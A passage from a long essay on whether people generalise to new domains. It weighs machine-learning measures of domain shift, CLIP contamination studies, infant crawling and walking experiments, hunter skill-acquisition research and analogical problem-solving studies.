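Amalric and Dehaene (2016) looked for the inherited help more directly in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*. They scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 people of equal academic standing in other fields. Each person heard short statements and had four seconds to think about each one before judging it true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about advanced algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and others were about history and nature.

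The mathematicians got about two-thirds right both on mathematics and on history and nature. The others did equally well on history and nature but got only 37 per cent right on mathematics, where guessing would give 33 per cent. When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in areas at the front, sides and lower back of the brain. These areas were largely the same for all four branches of mathematics and overlapped little with those for language. The same network responds to numbers and formulas in people who aren't mathematicians, and part of it is involved in perceiving number in infants and untrained monkeys.

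Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result, since easy mathematical statements activated these areas more than hard statements about history and nature did. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2017) described this as neuronal recycling, in which higher mathematics reuses areas involved in time, number and space. He also mentioned the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's view that language lets people combine these older systems and go beyond their original limits.

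If Dehaene is right, mathematics is a poor example of a skill with no evolved prior. But the people in other fields had the same evolved circuits and did barely better than chance, so the circuits alone don't make anybody good at topology. The mathematicians' years of study must have contributed a great deal, unless people with unusual brains are more likely to become mathematicians.

Brain scans can't show which of these happened. Daniel Ansari, a neuroscientist who reviewed the paper for the journal, said in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that nobody yet knows whether basic arithmetic lays the foundation for higher mathematics or whether expertise changes how people do arithmetic. He suggested teaching advanced concepts to non-mathematicians and watching what changes. *Math on cortex*, a later study of experts following long proofs,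 also warns that learning mathematics seems to involve a mixture of general and specialised processes, with simple skills such as comparing numbers playing only a limited causal role.

Sutskever's claim therefore looks too strong for mathematics, since people seem to build it partly on inherited intuitions about number and space. Amalric and Dehaene didn't test programmers, so their results don't show whether coding has a similar foundation. In both subjects, a small inherited advantage could still matter a lot, because a child who finds the first steps easy has more time and reason to practise the next ones.

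## How to tell whether a domain is new

People who agree on what counts as training can still disagree about whether carpet or big game is a new domain. A baby who learned to crawl on hardwood has never touched carpet, and a man who hunts larvae has never tracked a buffalo, but most of us would call only the buffalo hunt new. Researchers in machine learning and psychology have tried to measure this difference. Most of their measures put big game further from larvae than carpet is from hardwood, but the threshold for a new domain differs between measures, and some apply to people only by analogy.

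### Different inputs and different answers

A company that trains a spam filter on its current users' email has a similar problem when a new user joins. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use this example to ask when a classifier that learned in one domain will do well in another. They define a domain as a pair. One half is a distribution of inputs, meaning which emails arrive and how often, and the other is a labelling rule, meaning which of those emails are spam. The learner trains in the source domain and then moves to the target domain. For any rule the learner might adopt, they prove that

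target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two domains. λ is the error of the best single rule for both domains, summed over the two. Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

Suppose the filter misclassifies 5 per cent of the current users' email, half the divergence is 0.10, and λ is 0.02. The filter will then misclassify at most 17 per cent of the new user's email (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17). If the new user's email is mostly unlike anybody else's, half the divergence might be 0.60, which raises the limit to 67 per cent. The limit also rises if the new user gets similar email to everyone else but wants most of the advertising that the others treat as spam. In that case λ might be 0.60, and with half the divergence back at 0.10, the limit is 75 per cent.

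A domain can be new because the inputs look different or because the right response to the same inputs is different. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) calls these covariate shift and posterior drift.

A high limit does not prove that the learner will fail. When only the divergence is high, the filter might still make no mistakes on the new email, because the usual signs of spam may work there too. A high λ, which reflects conflicting answers, is more serious because it guarantees failure for a learner that did well before and learns nothing more. For every rule available to the learner, the errors on the old and new email add up to at least λ. If λ is 0.60, a filter with an error of 0.05 on the old email must therefore have an error of at least 0.55 on the new email.

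Carpet is mostly a case of unfamiliar inputs. It looks and feels different from hardwood, but much the same movements work on both, so λ is small. The baby may well succeed at once, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Grabbing works for larvae and would probably be fatal with buffalo, but a single rule could cover both animals: grab larvae, and stay downwind of buffalo. The two are easy to tell apart, so λ is close to zero for any brain that can hold such a rule. But nothing in larva hunting would lead anyone to adopt the part about buffalo, and the formula represents this as a very large divergence. Half the divergence can be as high as 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem can't establish whether the hunter will succeed. The right answers conflict more clearly for a British driver in France, where the roads look much like those at home but she has to keep to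 the other side.

The divergence also depends on the learner. It is twice the largest change between the two domains in how often two of the learner's possible rules disagree. If an animal can't see colour, none of its rules can use colour, so moving from a brown floor to an otherwise identical grey one adds nothing to the divergence. The same move can be new for an animal that does see colour.

Thalmann and Schulz (2025) describe a study by Vermaercke and colleagues in which people and rats learned to sort items into two categories. In one version, the correct answer depended on combining two features, so no simple rule worked. Both species learned the training items equally well. On new items, the rats did about as well as before, but the people did substantially worse, which Thalmann and Schulz attribute to people relying too much on simple rules. The same new items were in practice further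 from what the people had learned than from what the rats had learned.

Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate divergence by collecting equal numbers of unlabelled examples from each domain and training a second classifier to tell the domains apart. The estimate is 2 × (1 − a − b), where a and b are the shares of each domain's examples that the best such classifier assigns to the wrong domain. The estimate is 0.8 if the classifier gets 30 per cent of each domain's examples wrong, and zero if it does no better than tossing a coin.

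Nobody can do this for a hunter, because nobody has a record of everything he has seen, but researchers can build simplified versions of human cases. In *How Infant-Like, Embodied Visual Experiences Can Support Generalization to In-The-Wild Images*, Sanyal, Michelson and Kunda (2025) modelled the change from a baby's play with objects, in which the baby sees a few things from many angles, to ordinary images, which show many things from few angles. Two classic methods of adapting a neural network to a new domain did badly. A method that used the visual peculiarities of object play did better, which suggests that success depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

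The bound concerns immediate performance, but Ben-David and colleagues also considered a learner with a little practice in the target domain. Such a learner can minimise a weighted average of its errors, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source. This average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ). With the original numbers, the maximum difference is 0.12 when α is 0, 0.06 when it is 0.5 and 0.03 when it is 0.75. The distance between the domains matters less as the learner relies more on new practice, just as it matters a great deal to a hunter on his first day and less after a few hunts. However, a handful of examples can mislead. In their tests on classifying opinions as positive or negative, a well-chosen weighting worked better than using either domain alone or treating all examples equally.

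### New to the learner or new to its designer

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game does not generalise at all, because no position in the game is new to it. Local generalisation covers new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system has not seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. At the time, Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, were capable of this.

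On this scale, crawling on carpet is local generalisation. Hunting big game is harder to place, because it is broad generalisation if all hunting is one category of related tasks, but extreme generalisation if hunting buffalo has only searching and patience in common with finding larvae. The levels are useful names for different claims about humans, but they don't determine which tasks are related.

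Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developer. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY could solve geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A puzzle might be new to the program, but the program's developer understood that kind of puzzle and had written the method for solving it. Chollet says that in such cases the developers are really the ones solving the problems.

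On one reading of human training, evolution is the nearest thing humans have to a developer. Carpet and big game are then new to the learner but not to the developer, while rocket engineering is new to both. Chollet credits humans with extreme generalisation whether newness is judged for the learner or the developer. For the learner, though, he cites how quickly people adapt to very novel situations "from little experience", which is learning efficiency rather than immediate performance.

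He then offers a formula for how much generalisation a task requires:

generalisation difficulty = H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

H stands for Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that can produce the test solution when it has the training solution to work from. The result is the share of the test solution that the training solution leaves unexplained. (Chollet's own wording describes it as the share that is explained, but his formula gives the opposite.)

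Suppose the shortest program for crawling on carpet is 100 bits long, and 20 bits are enough to derive it from the program for hardwood. The generalisation difficulty is 20/100, or 0.2. If the shortest program for hunting big game is also 100 bits long but needs 90 bits beyond the program for larvae, the difficulty is 0.9. Chollet's second version also accounts for what the learner started with. If evolution supplied 50 of the missing 90 bits, perhaps as an ability to predict where a moving animal will go, the difficulty of big game falls to 0.4.

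The distance between two domains depends on which one a person learns first. In this example the two hunting programs have about 10 bits in common. If the program for larvae is 20 bits long, somebody who already hunts big game needs about 10 more bits to hunt larvae. That is a difficulty of 0.5, compared with 0.9 in the other direction. This seems right, since learning the harder skill first often leaves less to learn.

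The formula compares the test with the shortest training solution, which may not be what the learner actually learned. In Chollet's example, a learner knows that the point at −0.75 on a line is false and the point at 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", and it wrongly labels a new point at −0.1 as false. A learner that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. Remembering both points takes more space than the rule, but the extra information helps with the new point. Similarly, a baby who has noticed more about hardwood than she needed to may find carpet easier than the formula implies.

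Chollet builds this quantity into his definition of intelligence. Leaving aside how much we value each task, a task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

If two learners reach the same standard on a task of difficulty 0.6, but one has used priors and experience totalling 0.6 and the other 1.2, the first scores twice as high. Fast learning therefore counts for more when the task is new, and very little if the learner already knew something similar.

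Nobody can compute the generalisation difficulty exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those never finish running, and there is no general way to tell in advance which. For hunting, there is no program at all. Chollet admits that he has not measured the difficulty of the puzzles in ARC, the test of abstract reasoning published with the paper. He planned to estimate it from how well people did on them. That is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but it can't help settle whether humans generalise far, because if a task counts as far away only when people struggle with it, people will by definition do well only at near tasks.

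### Nine kinds of distance

Psychologists had argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that they had made little progress because they hadn't specified in what respect the new task was far from the old one, and so were comparing "apples and oranges". Barnett and Ceci listed nine dimensions, three for what a person transfers and six for the context. On the knowledge domain dimension, for instance, biology to botany is near transfer and science to art is far transfer.

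The table applies the nine dimensions to carpet and big game, with some plausible details filled in.

| Dimension | Hardwood to carpet | Larvae to big game |
|---|---|---|
| Skill learned | The same movements | At most general habits, such as patience |
| Change in performance | Perhaps a little slower | A different approach |
| Demands on memory | Almost none | Working out which lessons still apply |
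| Knowledge domain | The same | Different prey, weapons and dangers |
| Physical context | Often the same house | From rotten logs to open country |
| Time since learning | Minutes or days | Perhaps years |
| Purpose | Reaching a toy or a parent | Food in both cases |
| Social context | Much the same | From working alone to working in a group |
| Format | Physical in both cases | Physical in both cases |

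Big game is further away than carpet on seven of the nine dimensions and no nearer on the other two, so we can rank the two cases without deciding how much weight each dimension should get. But we need those weights to compare some other cases. Using school arithmetic in a shop changes the place and purpose but not the subject, while applying a physics rule in an economics exam changes the subject but not much else. Which is further depends on how much each of these changes matters. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, comparisons of general intelligence depend on weights in the same way.

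Barnett and Ceci conclude that looking for a single measure of the size of far transfer is misguided. They see substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but say that researchers have not tested the conditions critical to many key questions. By the same reasoning, "Do humans generalise to new domains?" has no single answer until we specify which dimensions have to change. Some of the nine dimensions also have little to do with new domains. A person who remembers how to solve an equation a year after the lesson has transferred the skill across time, but not to a new domain.

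The taxonomy did not end the confusion. Dinsmore (2014) cites a review which found that many educational psychology studies from 2003 to 2009 did not define transfer. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of brain-training research, says its author knew of no official method for deciding whether a result was near or far. Under the review's own guidelines, a result on a memory test that closely resembles the training game counts as near transfer, and a result on a test of memory in general counts as far transfer. *Impact of Innovative Emotion Training in Preschool and Kindergarten Children* suggests that near and far transfer may lie on a continuum, and attributes part of the disagreement about whether far transfer is possible to the lack of a shared definition.

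### Inside and outside the range of experience

The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation doesn't define new domains well when each example has many features. People often say that an AI system only interpolates, meaning that it fills in gaps between the examples it has seen, and that real generalisation requires extrapolating beyond them.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a standard geometrical definition, in which a new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation if it falls outside. If each case is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. If each case is a pair of numbers, we can plot the cases as dots on paper, and the hull is the area inside an elastic band stretched around them.

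Suppose a baby has crawled on 99 floors, each with 100 features that vary independently, such as friction, warmth and slope. The next floor has a 98 per cent chance of falling within the range of the previous 99 on any one feature, and a 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, chance of doing so on all 100. Interpolation is even less likely, because the floor must also fall inside the convex hull of the previous floors, which is smaller than the region these ranges allow. Crawling on the next floor will therefore probably be extrapolation, even if it is another hardwood floor.

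Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. The researchers found the same pattern in three standard image collections. They converted each image into a list of 512 numbers and kept a random selection of those numbers. When they kept 10, between 81 and 95 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the collection and the conversion method. The share fell to between 12 and 52 per cent when they kept 20, and to between 0 and 22 per cent when they kept 30.

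The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they were about as familiar as test images can be. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's models are almost always extrapolating, and that this doesn't indicate how well they will perform. A second hardwood floor, a carpet and a buffalo are probably all extrapolation by this definition, so it can't distinguish between the commenter's two examples. It also undermines any claim that humans are special because they extrapolate, since image classifiers do too.

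*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that images have many dimensions only on the surface, and often lie on a simpler structure with fewer. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this. If all the data lie on a circle, a single number, the angle, describes each point. But the convex hull of any 20 of those points is a polygon, and every other point on the circle lies outside it. So they are right that a simple underlying structure doesn't bring new cases inside the hull. Yet a new point on the circle lies between two old ones in an obvious sense, and a learner that had discovered the circle would have no trouble with it. The convex hull is therefore a poor measure of what people mean by "between", and a better one would depend on what structure the learner has found.

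Other researchers use "out of distribution" for unfamiliar answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal and Netanyahu (2025) searched for materials with properties more extreme than any in the training data. Their method, which uses analogies between known and new examples, picked out three times as many of these materials as methods that don't use analogies. The hunter would face a similar problem if he had to judge the strength of an animal far stronger than any he had met. A domain can be new in this sense even when its inputs look familiar, because their answers can fall outside the known range.

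Thalmann and Schulz instead distinguish domains by their features. Generalisation is in-domain when it extends to new values of features that varied during learning, and out-of-domain when it applies an abstract pattern to features that did not vary. In one example of out-of-domain generalisation, seven-month-old babies who had heard syllables in the pattern ABA recognised the pattern in new syllables. In another, adults who learned to sort rows of bars by whether their lengths steadily increased could apply the same rule to the brightness of circles.

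This comes closest to the intuition about the two examples. Carpet has more friction and more give than hardwood, but a crawling baby has already dealt with some variation in both. Hunting big game depends on wind direction and how fast the animal flees, which don't matter when collecting larvae. The distinction still depends on how we list the features, because "how to get close to food" varies in both kinds of hunting. Thalmann and Schulz propose that transfer between tasks depends mainly on whether a person can use the same mental representations in both. For example, a flute player can use their knowledge of musical notes at the piano. On this view, whether hunting big game is new to the larva hunter depends partly on what he learned while hunting larvae.

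### Tests that were less new than they looked

A domain can also look new to researchers when the learner has plenty of experience with it. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learned from captioned pictures collected from the web, which has many drawings. Its skill at recognising objects in sketches, paintings and other renditions, as well as in photographs, was therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it seemed.

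*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP had just seen near-copies of the test images. The researchers removed images from a public training set until the rest were no more similar to the test images than those in ImageNet, a standard collection made up mostly of photographs. Performance fell by 10.8 per cent on a test made of sketches and by 4.8 per cent on one made of various renditions. These are relative falls, so a score of 50 would become 44.6 on the first test and 47.6 on the second. The study concluded that near-copies were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

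*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) accepted that result but pointed out that many other drawings had stayed in the training data. The study trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, much as Ben-David and colleagues recommend for measuring divergence, and used it to build one training set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did significantly worse on renditions. The study attributes CLIP's original success to the renditions in its training data rather than to any intrinsic ability to generalise to new domains.

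The problem is subtler in materials science. To test whether a model can predict the properties of unfamiliar materials, researchers may train it without any compounds that contain a particular element, such as hydrogen, and then test it on those compounds. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined where the test compounds lay in the model's own representation of materials. In the easy tests, most were in regions the training data already covered, while in the difficult tests they lay outside those regions.

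The materials study found that more data and longer training steadily improved predictions, as researchers often expect, when the test compounds lay inside the region the training data covered. Outside that region, scaling up helped only slightly or even made predictions worse. Anyone who counted every element left out of the training data as a new domain would have concluded that scaling produces far generalisation, mainly because many of those domains were not new to the model.

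The CLIP and materials results are slightly different kinds of correction. The drawings were in CLIP's training data whether or not the model learned anything from them, and anyone could have checked. The missing compounds were absent from the materials model's training data, but they still fell within its range because the model had learned a representation in which they resembled the compounds it was trained on. One could call that a failure to test generalisation, or equally a successful generalisation to a new element.

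The same ambiguity affects the human case, because a sceptic can attribute any success to earlier preparation. If we call a domain familiar whenever a learner succeeds in it, no learner can ever count as having generalised to a new one. To avoid this, researchers have to decide what makes a domain new before they see how well the learner does.

Contamination of the CLIP kind is also a risk with people. A man who has hunted only larvae may have grown up among people who hunt buffalo, heard their stories and helped to carry the meat home. If his first buffalo hunt goes well, the reason may be these experiences rather than anything he learned from hunting larvae. Thalmann and Schulz say that separating generalisation from experience is difficult with people as well as with AI systems, which is why psychologists often invent artificial objects that no participant can have seen before. They recommend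 testing with several unfamiliar tasks from different domains. But tasks with artificial objects can be very unlike anything people do in ordinary life. For real skills such as crawling and hunting, researchers have to find out what each person has already done, which is feasible for a baby who has been crawling for a few weeks but much harder for an adult hunter.

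## What studies of crawling, hunting and problem solving show

### Crawling on a new surface

Nobody seems to have tested whether babies who learn to crawl on hardwood can also crawl on carpet, probably because the answer is obvious from everyday experience. Psychologists have tested stranger surfaces, though. In *Detection of the Traversability of Surfaces by Crawling and Walking Infants*, Eleanor Gibson and colleagues (1987) placed babies at one end of a walkway and had a parent call them from the other. The walkway was either rigid plywood or a waterbed, which rippled at a touch. Babies who could crawl but not yet walk set off across both with little hesitation. Babies who could walk did so on the plywood, but they stopped to look at the waterbed and feel it, and often crossed it on hands and knees.

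A waterbed differs from hardwood much more than carpet does, so the commenter's first example easily holds. *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) suggests why. A baby's body, skills and surroundings keep changing, so a fixed set of movements would soon stop working. Babies instead learn to adjust their movements to whatever they meet, and experienced crawlers can do this on unfamiliar ground.

"Perform well" is a modest standard here, because even experienced crawlers fall about 17 times an hour at 12 months. They have the same trouble on familiar floors, so the falls aren't evidence that they cope badly with new ones.

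Slopes are a harder test than carpet, because a baby who misjudges one can tumble down it. In *Learning in the Development of Infant Locomotion* (1997), Karen Adolph followed about 30 babies from their first weeks of crawling until they could walk. She encouraged them to go up and down a walkway that tilted from flat to 36 degrees. New crawlers went head first down slopes far too steep for them, and an experimenter had to catch them. After some months of crawling, they attempted the slopes they could manage and either refused the steeper ones or slid down them backwards.

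Babies who first met the slopes late in the study did about as well as those who had practised on them every few weeks. Crawling at home, mostly on flat floors, had apparently taught them to judge slopes they had never seen. This is a better example of human generalisation than the carpet one, though it still involves one activity and one way of moving.

### Caution in a new posture

The same babies did much worse when they learned to walk. They walked straight over the edge of slopes they had refused to crawl down a few weeks earlier. Despite their months of crawling, their judgement took about as long to improve as it had the first time.

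Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, found a similar failure when she tested nine-month-olds at the edge of an adjustable gap, with something to reach for on the other side. Babies usually learn to sit at about six months and to crawl at about eight and a half, so these babies were experienced at sitting but new to crawling. They avoided leaning over gaps that were too wide when they sat at the edge, but when they approached the same gaps on hands and knees, they tried to reach across and fell in.

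Each baby in the gap study served as its own comparison, so differences between cautious and bold children can't explain the result. An earlier experiment by Rader and colleagues (1980), described by Adolph, Ishak and colleagues, also compared each baby with itself. It used a visual cliff, a sheet of strong glass over what looks like a sheer drop. Babies who refused to crawl onto the glass rolled over the edge moments later when the experimenters put them in a wheeled baby walker.

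Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, compared 16 experienced crawlers with 17 new walkers, all 12 months old, at a real drop-off with no glass. The crawlers refused risky drops, while the walkers repeatedly stepped over the edge. According to the Society for Research in Child Development, the new walkers even tried to walk off the highest drop, 90 centimetres. When a drop was too high to walk down, experienced walkers found another way down, such as backing over the edge, so the caution babies acquire doesn't seem to be a fear of heights.

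Adolph concludes that sitting, crawling and walking each have their own control system, and that a baby learns separately in each posture how far she can go before losing her balance. On this account, a baby at the edge of a gap judges it against her own stability, and she can't work out how stable she is in one posture from how stable she is in another.

Babies therefore cope well with an unfamiliar surface when they are in a practised posture, but badly with a familiar one when the posture is new. The new posture changes the right response to the same gap, and a learner finds that kind of conflict harder than unfamiliar inputs. Someone who judged domains by how the world looks would have expected babies to have more trouble with a waterbed, which is unfamiliar, than with the edge of a gap they had just been looking at while sitting.

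A defender of human generality could say that the failure is nearly unavoidable, because knowing how far she can lean while sitting doesn't tell a baby how far she can reach while crawling. That explains why her limits don't carry over, but a more general learner would at least have learned that edges are worth checking. The new walkers could have stopped to test the drop with a foot, but most of them kept walking. Still, these babies were in their first weeks of a new skill, whereas an adult who tries ice skating for the first time usually holds on to the barrier. The studies show that far transfer is missing at one year old, but it could develop later.

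### How long hunters take to learn

The commenter's second example is that people who have learned to hunt fly larvae need further training before they can hunt big game. Anthropologists know a good deal about how long hunters take to become skilled, but they have mostly measured how skill changes with age rather than with practice.

The largest study, *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020), uses 23,747 records of hunts by 1,821 people, most of them men, at 40 sites from the Canadian Arctic to New Guinea. The average hunter's skill peaks at 33, but he already has 89 per cent of his maximum skill at 18 and doesn't fall below that level again until after 56.

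Nobody can observe skill directly, so Koster and colleagues inferred it from the meat that hunters brought home. They assumed that

harvest = S^η × L^β × α

where S is the hunter's skill, L is the time he spends and α covers help from companions, dogs and guns. The exponents measure how strongly skill and time affect the harvest. If η is 3, for example, a hunter with 89 per cent of maximum skill brings home only about 70 per cent as much meat (0.89³), other things being equal. They then assumed that skill at age x is

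S(x) = e^(−mx) × (1 − e^(−kx))^b

The first factor stands for the slow decline of the body, and the second for knowledge, strength and everything else that grows with age. If k is 0.1, m is 0.005 and b is 1, skill is 0.60 at age 10, 0.78 at 20, 0.82 at 30, 0.80 at 40 and 0.74 at 60. Growth slows as there is less left to learn, while the decline continues at the same rate, so the curve has a long, nearly level top.

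This curve is least reliable at the youngest ages, which are the ones that matter for learning. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* reports that only 7 per cent of the observations came from people under 20, and 0.2 per cent from children under 10. More than 14,000 of the records, about 60 per cent, came from one people, the Aché of Paraguay. The averages also hide large differences. Hunters peak at about 24 in two of the societies and at 45 in another, and some hunters have only half the skill of others in the same community.

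The study shows that people in hunting societies are good hunters by early adulthood, which is consistent with ten or more years of practice. An 18-year-old with 89 per cent of maximum skill has not necessarily learned quickly, because he may have been shooting at birds since he was five and listening to hunters for longer.

Some hunting skills take much longer to learn than others. Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006), in *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, studied the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. They interviewed 59 men every other day for about nine months and recorded 420 trips and 654 kills.

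| Measure | Approximate age at peak |
|---|---|
| Noticing tracks, sounds, smells and droppings | Mid-20s |
| Physical strength | 29 |
| Finding the animals themselves | 37 |
| Killing an animal | 39 |
| Calories brought home per hour | 45 |

If hunting depended only on strength, the last three measures should have peaked at about the same age as strength. Gurven and colleagues conclude that the hardest parts of hunting can take another ten to twenty years to learn after a man is fully grown. The hard part is finding an animal and getting into position before it escapes. Aiming does not seem to be one of the hardest parts, because success in bow-and-arrow contests at 16 metres depended mostly on body weight.

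The statistics are weaker than this conclusion suggests. Age and body size rise together in young men, and when Gurven and colleagues included both in their analysis of calories per hour, neither was clearly significant in most versions. Older men may also have more children to feed and so try harder, although men of all ages were about equally likely to chase an animal they encountered.

The late peaks look less typical now than they did in 2006. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* cites data from 40 sites and a later study of Tsimane skills as evidence that people become proficient earlier and stay at a steadier level than anthropologists had thought. *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* found that people who knew more about the local environment did not bring home more food, although how returns varied with age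 depended on how hard the food was to get. So hunting probably takes years to learn, but not decades for most people.

### People who start late

Outsiders who take up hunting as adults are closer to what the commenter had in mind. Walker, Hill and colleagues (2002) write in *Age-dependency in hunting ability among the Ache of Eastern Paraguay* that no anthropologist has reported hunting as well as the people they studied, and that most anthropologists make a kill only if a local hunter leads them to the animal. Yet anthropologists seem to gather fruit and other plant foods about as efficiently as more experienced people.

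This contrast is relevant to the commenter's example because people mostly gather fly larvae rather than hunt them. If larvae are like fruit, a newcomer could collect them fairly well within days. In that case, the example compares a task nearly anyone can pick up with one that takes years to learn, and most of the gap comes from the difficulty of hunting big game rather than from switching between the two tasks.

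Walker and colleagues also started an experiment. Aché men used to hunt almost every day they were healthy, but by 2000 many young men on the reservation had hardly hunted. The researchers paid 11 of these men, aged 14 to 37, about three dollars a day to hunt and to keep a diary. Over thirteen months, the men recorded 595 days and 3,796 hours of hunting, an average of about 54 days and 345 hours each. Gurven and colleagues report that the men didn't improve. They found no more animals per hour at the end than at the start, were no more likely to kill the ones they chased and brought home no more meat for their time.

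Of all the results in the hunting literature, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the view that people learn new things quickly. Unlike the stranded explorers Burke and Wills, these men had food, time and expert neighbours, and their own grandfathers had lived by hunting. But 54 days spread over a year is perhaps two months of hunting by the older standard, which may be too little practice to improve much. Eleven men are also too few for a small improvement to show.

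Tsimane men who grow up away from the forest and try to learn to hunt later also rarely become as good as those who grew up hunting. They tend to rely on dogs or hunt at night with torches. Gurven and colleagues mention that Tsimane boys spend hundreds of hours listening to hunting stories before they hunt seriously, which a man who starts at 25 has missed. These observations fit the cultural explanation of humans' range of skills better than the idea that a clever adult can master anything he tries.

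### Hunters who change prey or weapons

The proper test of the larvae example would follow hunters experienced with one kind of prey as they switch to another. No such study seems to exist. Gurven and colleagues wrote in 2006 that nobody knew whether small and large game require different mental skills, and that researchers had yet to study the question systematically. The later study of 40 sites doesn't answer the question, because it represents each hunter's overall ability as a single level of skill.

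Some of the Tsimane results bear on the question indirectly. Men are about as good as they will get at finding pacas (large rodents) and coatis by the age of 20. They peak at about 35 for monkeys and deer, and at 45 to 50 for collared peccaries (wild pigs). A man who has peaked at finding pacas may therefore keep improving at finding peccaries for another 25 years, which suggests that skill with one animal isn't enough for another. But dogs are especially helpful in finding pacas and coatis, which may partly explain the early peak.

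*How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues, 2017) reviews how children learn in many foraging societies. Children hunt small animals by late childhood and start hunting big game last. The commenter's example implies the same order, although parents may keep children from hunting big game because it is dangerous or because the children are too weak to draw a heavy bow.

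The evidence on weapons is similarly indirect. Tsimane hunters killed 57 per cent of the animals they met when they had guns and 48 per cent when they didn't, and after adjustment for the kind of animal and other differences, a gun more than doubled the odds of a kill. This doesn't show how long an archer takes to get used to a shotgun. Finding and approaching the animal is the hard part, and a gun changes neither much, so a good archer would probably keep most of his advantage. Among the groups Gurven and colleagues know, the gap between men of 20 and men of 40 is smaller where people rely less on bows and other difficult methods. It is about fourfold among the Aché and twofold among the Tsimane, so modern equipment may replace some of the skill that experience used to supply.

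Even a study that showed larva hunters struggling with big game would not measure transfer. It would also need a group who had never hunted anything. Psychologists sometimes express transfer as a saving:

saving = (T₀ − T₁) / T₀

T₀ is the time a complete beginner needs to reach some standard, and T₁ is the time someone with related experience needs. If beginners take ten years to become good at hunting buffalo and larva hunters take nine, experience of hunting larvae cuts the time by 10 per cent. The larva hunters would still "need further training", as the commenter said, but that would also be true if they took two years, a saving of 80 per cent.

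The commenter was therefore right about both examples in the sense intended. Crawling carries over to carpet, and nothing suggests that anybody can hunt big game well without learning how. But nobody has measured transfer in hunting, so the examples don't show that it is strong for crawling and weak for hunting. The hunting studies weaken the existence proof as evidence that people do well in new domains at once. They also raise some doubt about how quickly people learn, since hunting is a skill we would expect evolution to have prepared us for.

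### The general and the surgeon

Psychologists can measure transfer much more precisely with puzzles, because a test takes less than an hour. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used a problem about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, while a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour receives the full dose.

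Before seeing this problem, some people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that go off if a large force passes. He divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together.

About 10 per cent of people found the converging-rays solution without a story, and about 30 per cent found it after reading about the general. When the experimenters added a hint that the story might be useful, roughly 75 per cent found it. The rates varied between experiments, and the groups were often small, but the hint made a large difference each time.

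The hint contains no information about medicine or rays, so people who succeeded only after the hint must already have had what they needed in memory, and were able to adapt it to a new subject once they knew where to look. With the hint, the story raised the success rate by about 65 percentage points (from 10% to 75%). When people had to notice the connection themselves, it raised the rate by only 20 points, less than a third as much.

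Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Someone who thinks people need fresh training can point out that most readers failed to apply an idea from a story they had read minutes earlier. Someone who thinks people generalise far can reply that warfare and surgery have almost nothing in common on the surface, yet three-quarters of people applied the idea after a one-sentence hint, which hardly counts as training. But in ordinary life nobody supplies the hint, and a person with a new problem has thousands of memories that might be relevant. Gick and Holyoak later found that people transferred the idea more often if they had first compared two different stories with the same solution, so experience can make useful connections easier to notice.

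### Rules that people extend

People do better when the new case belongs to the same task. In *Extrapolation* (1997), Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel taught people how one quantity depended on another, such as how a dose of an unknown substance affected an imaginary creature. Participants saw doses only from the middle of the range and got feedback after each guess. They then had to predict the effects of doses higher or lower than any they had seen.

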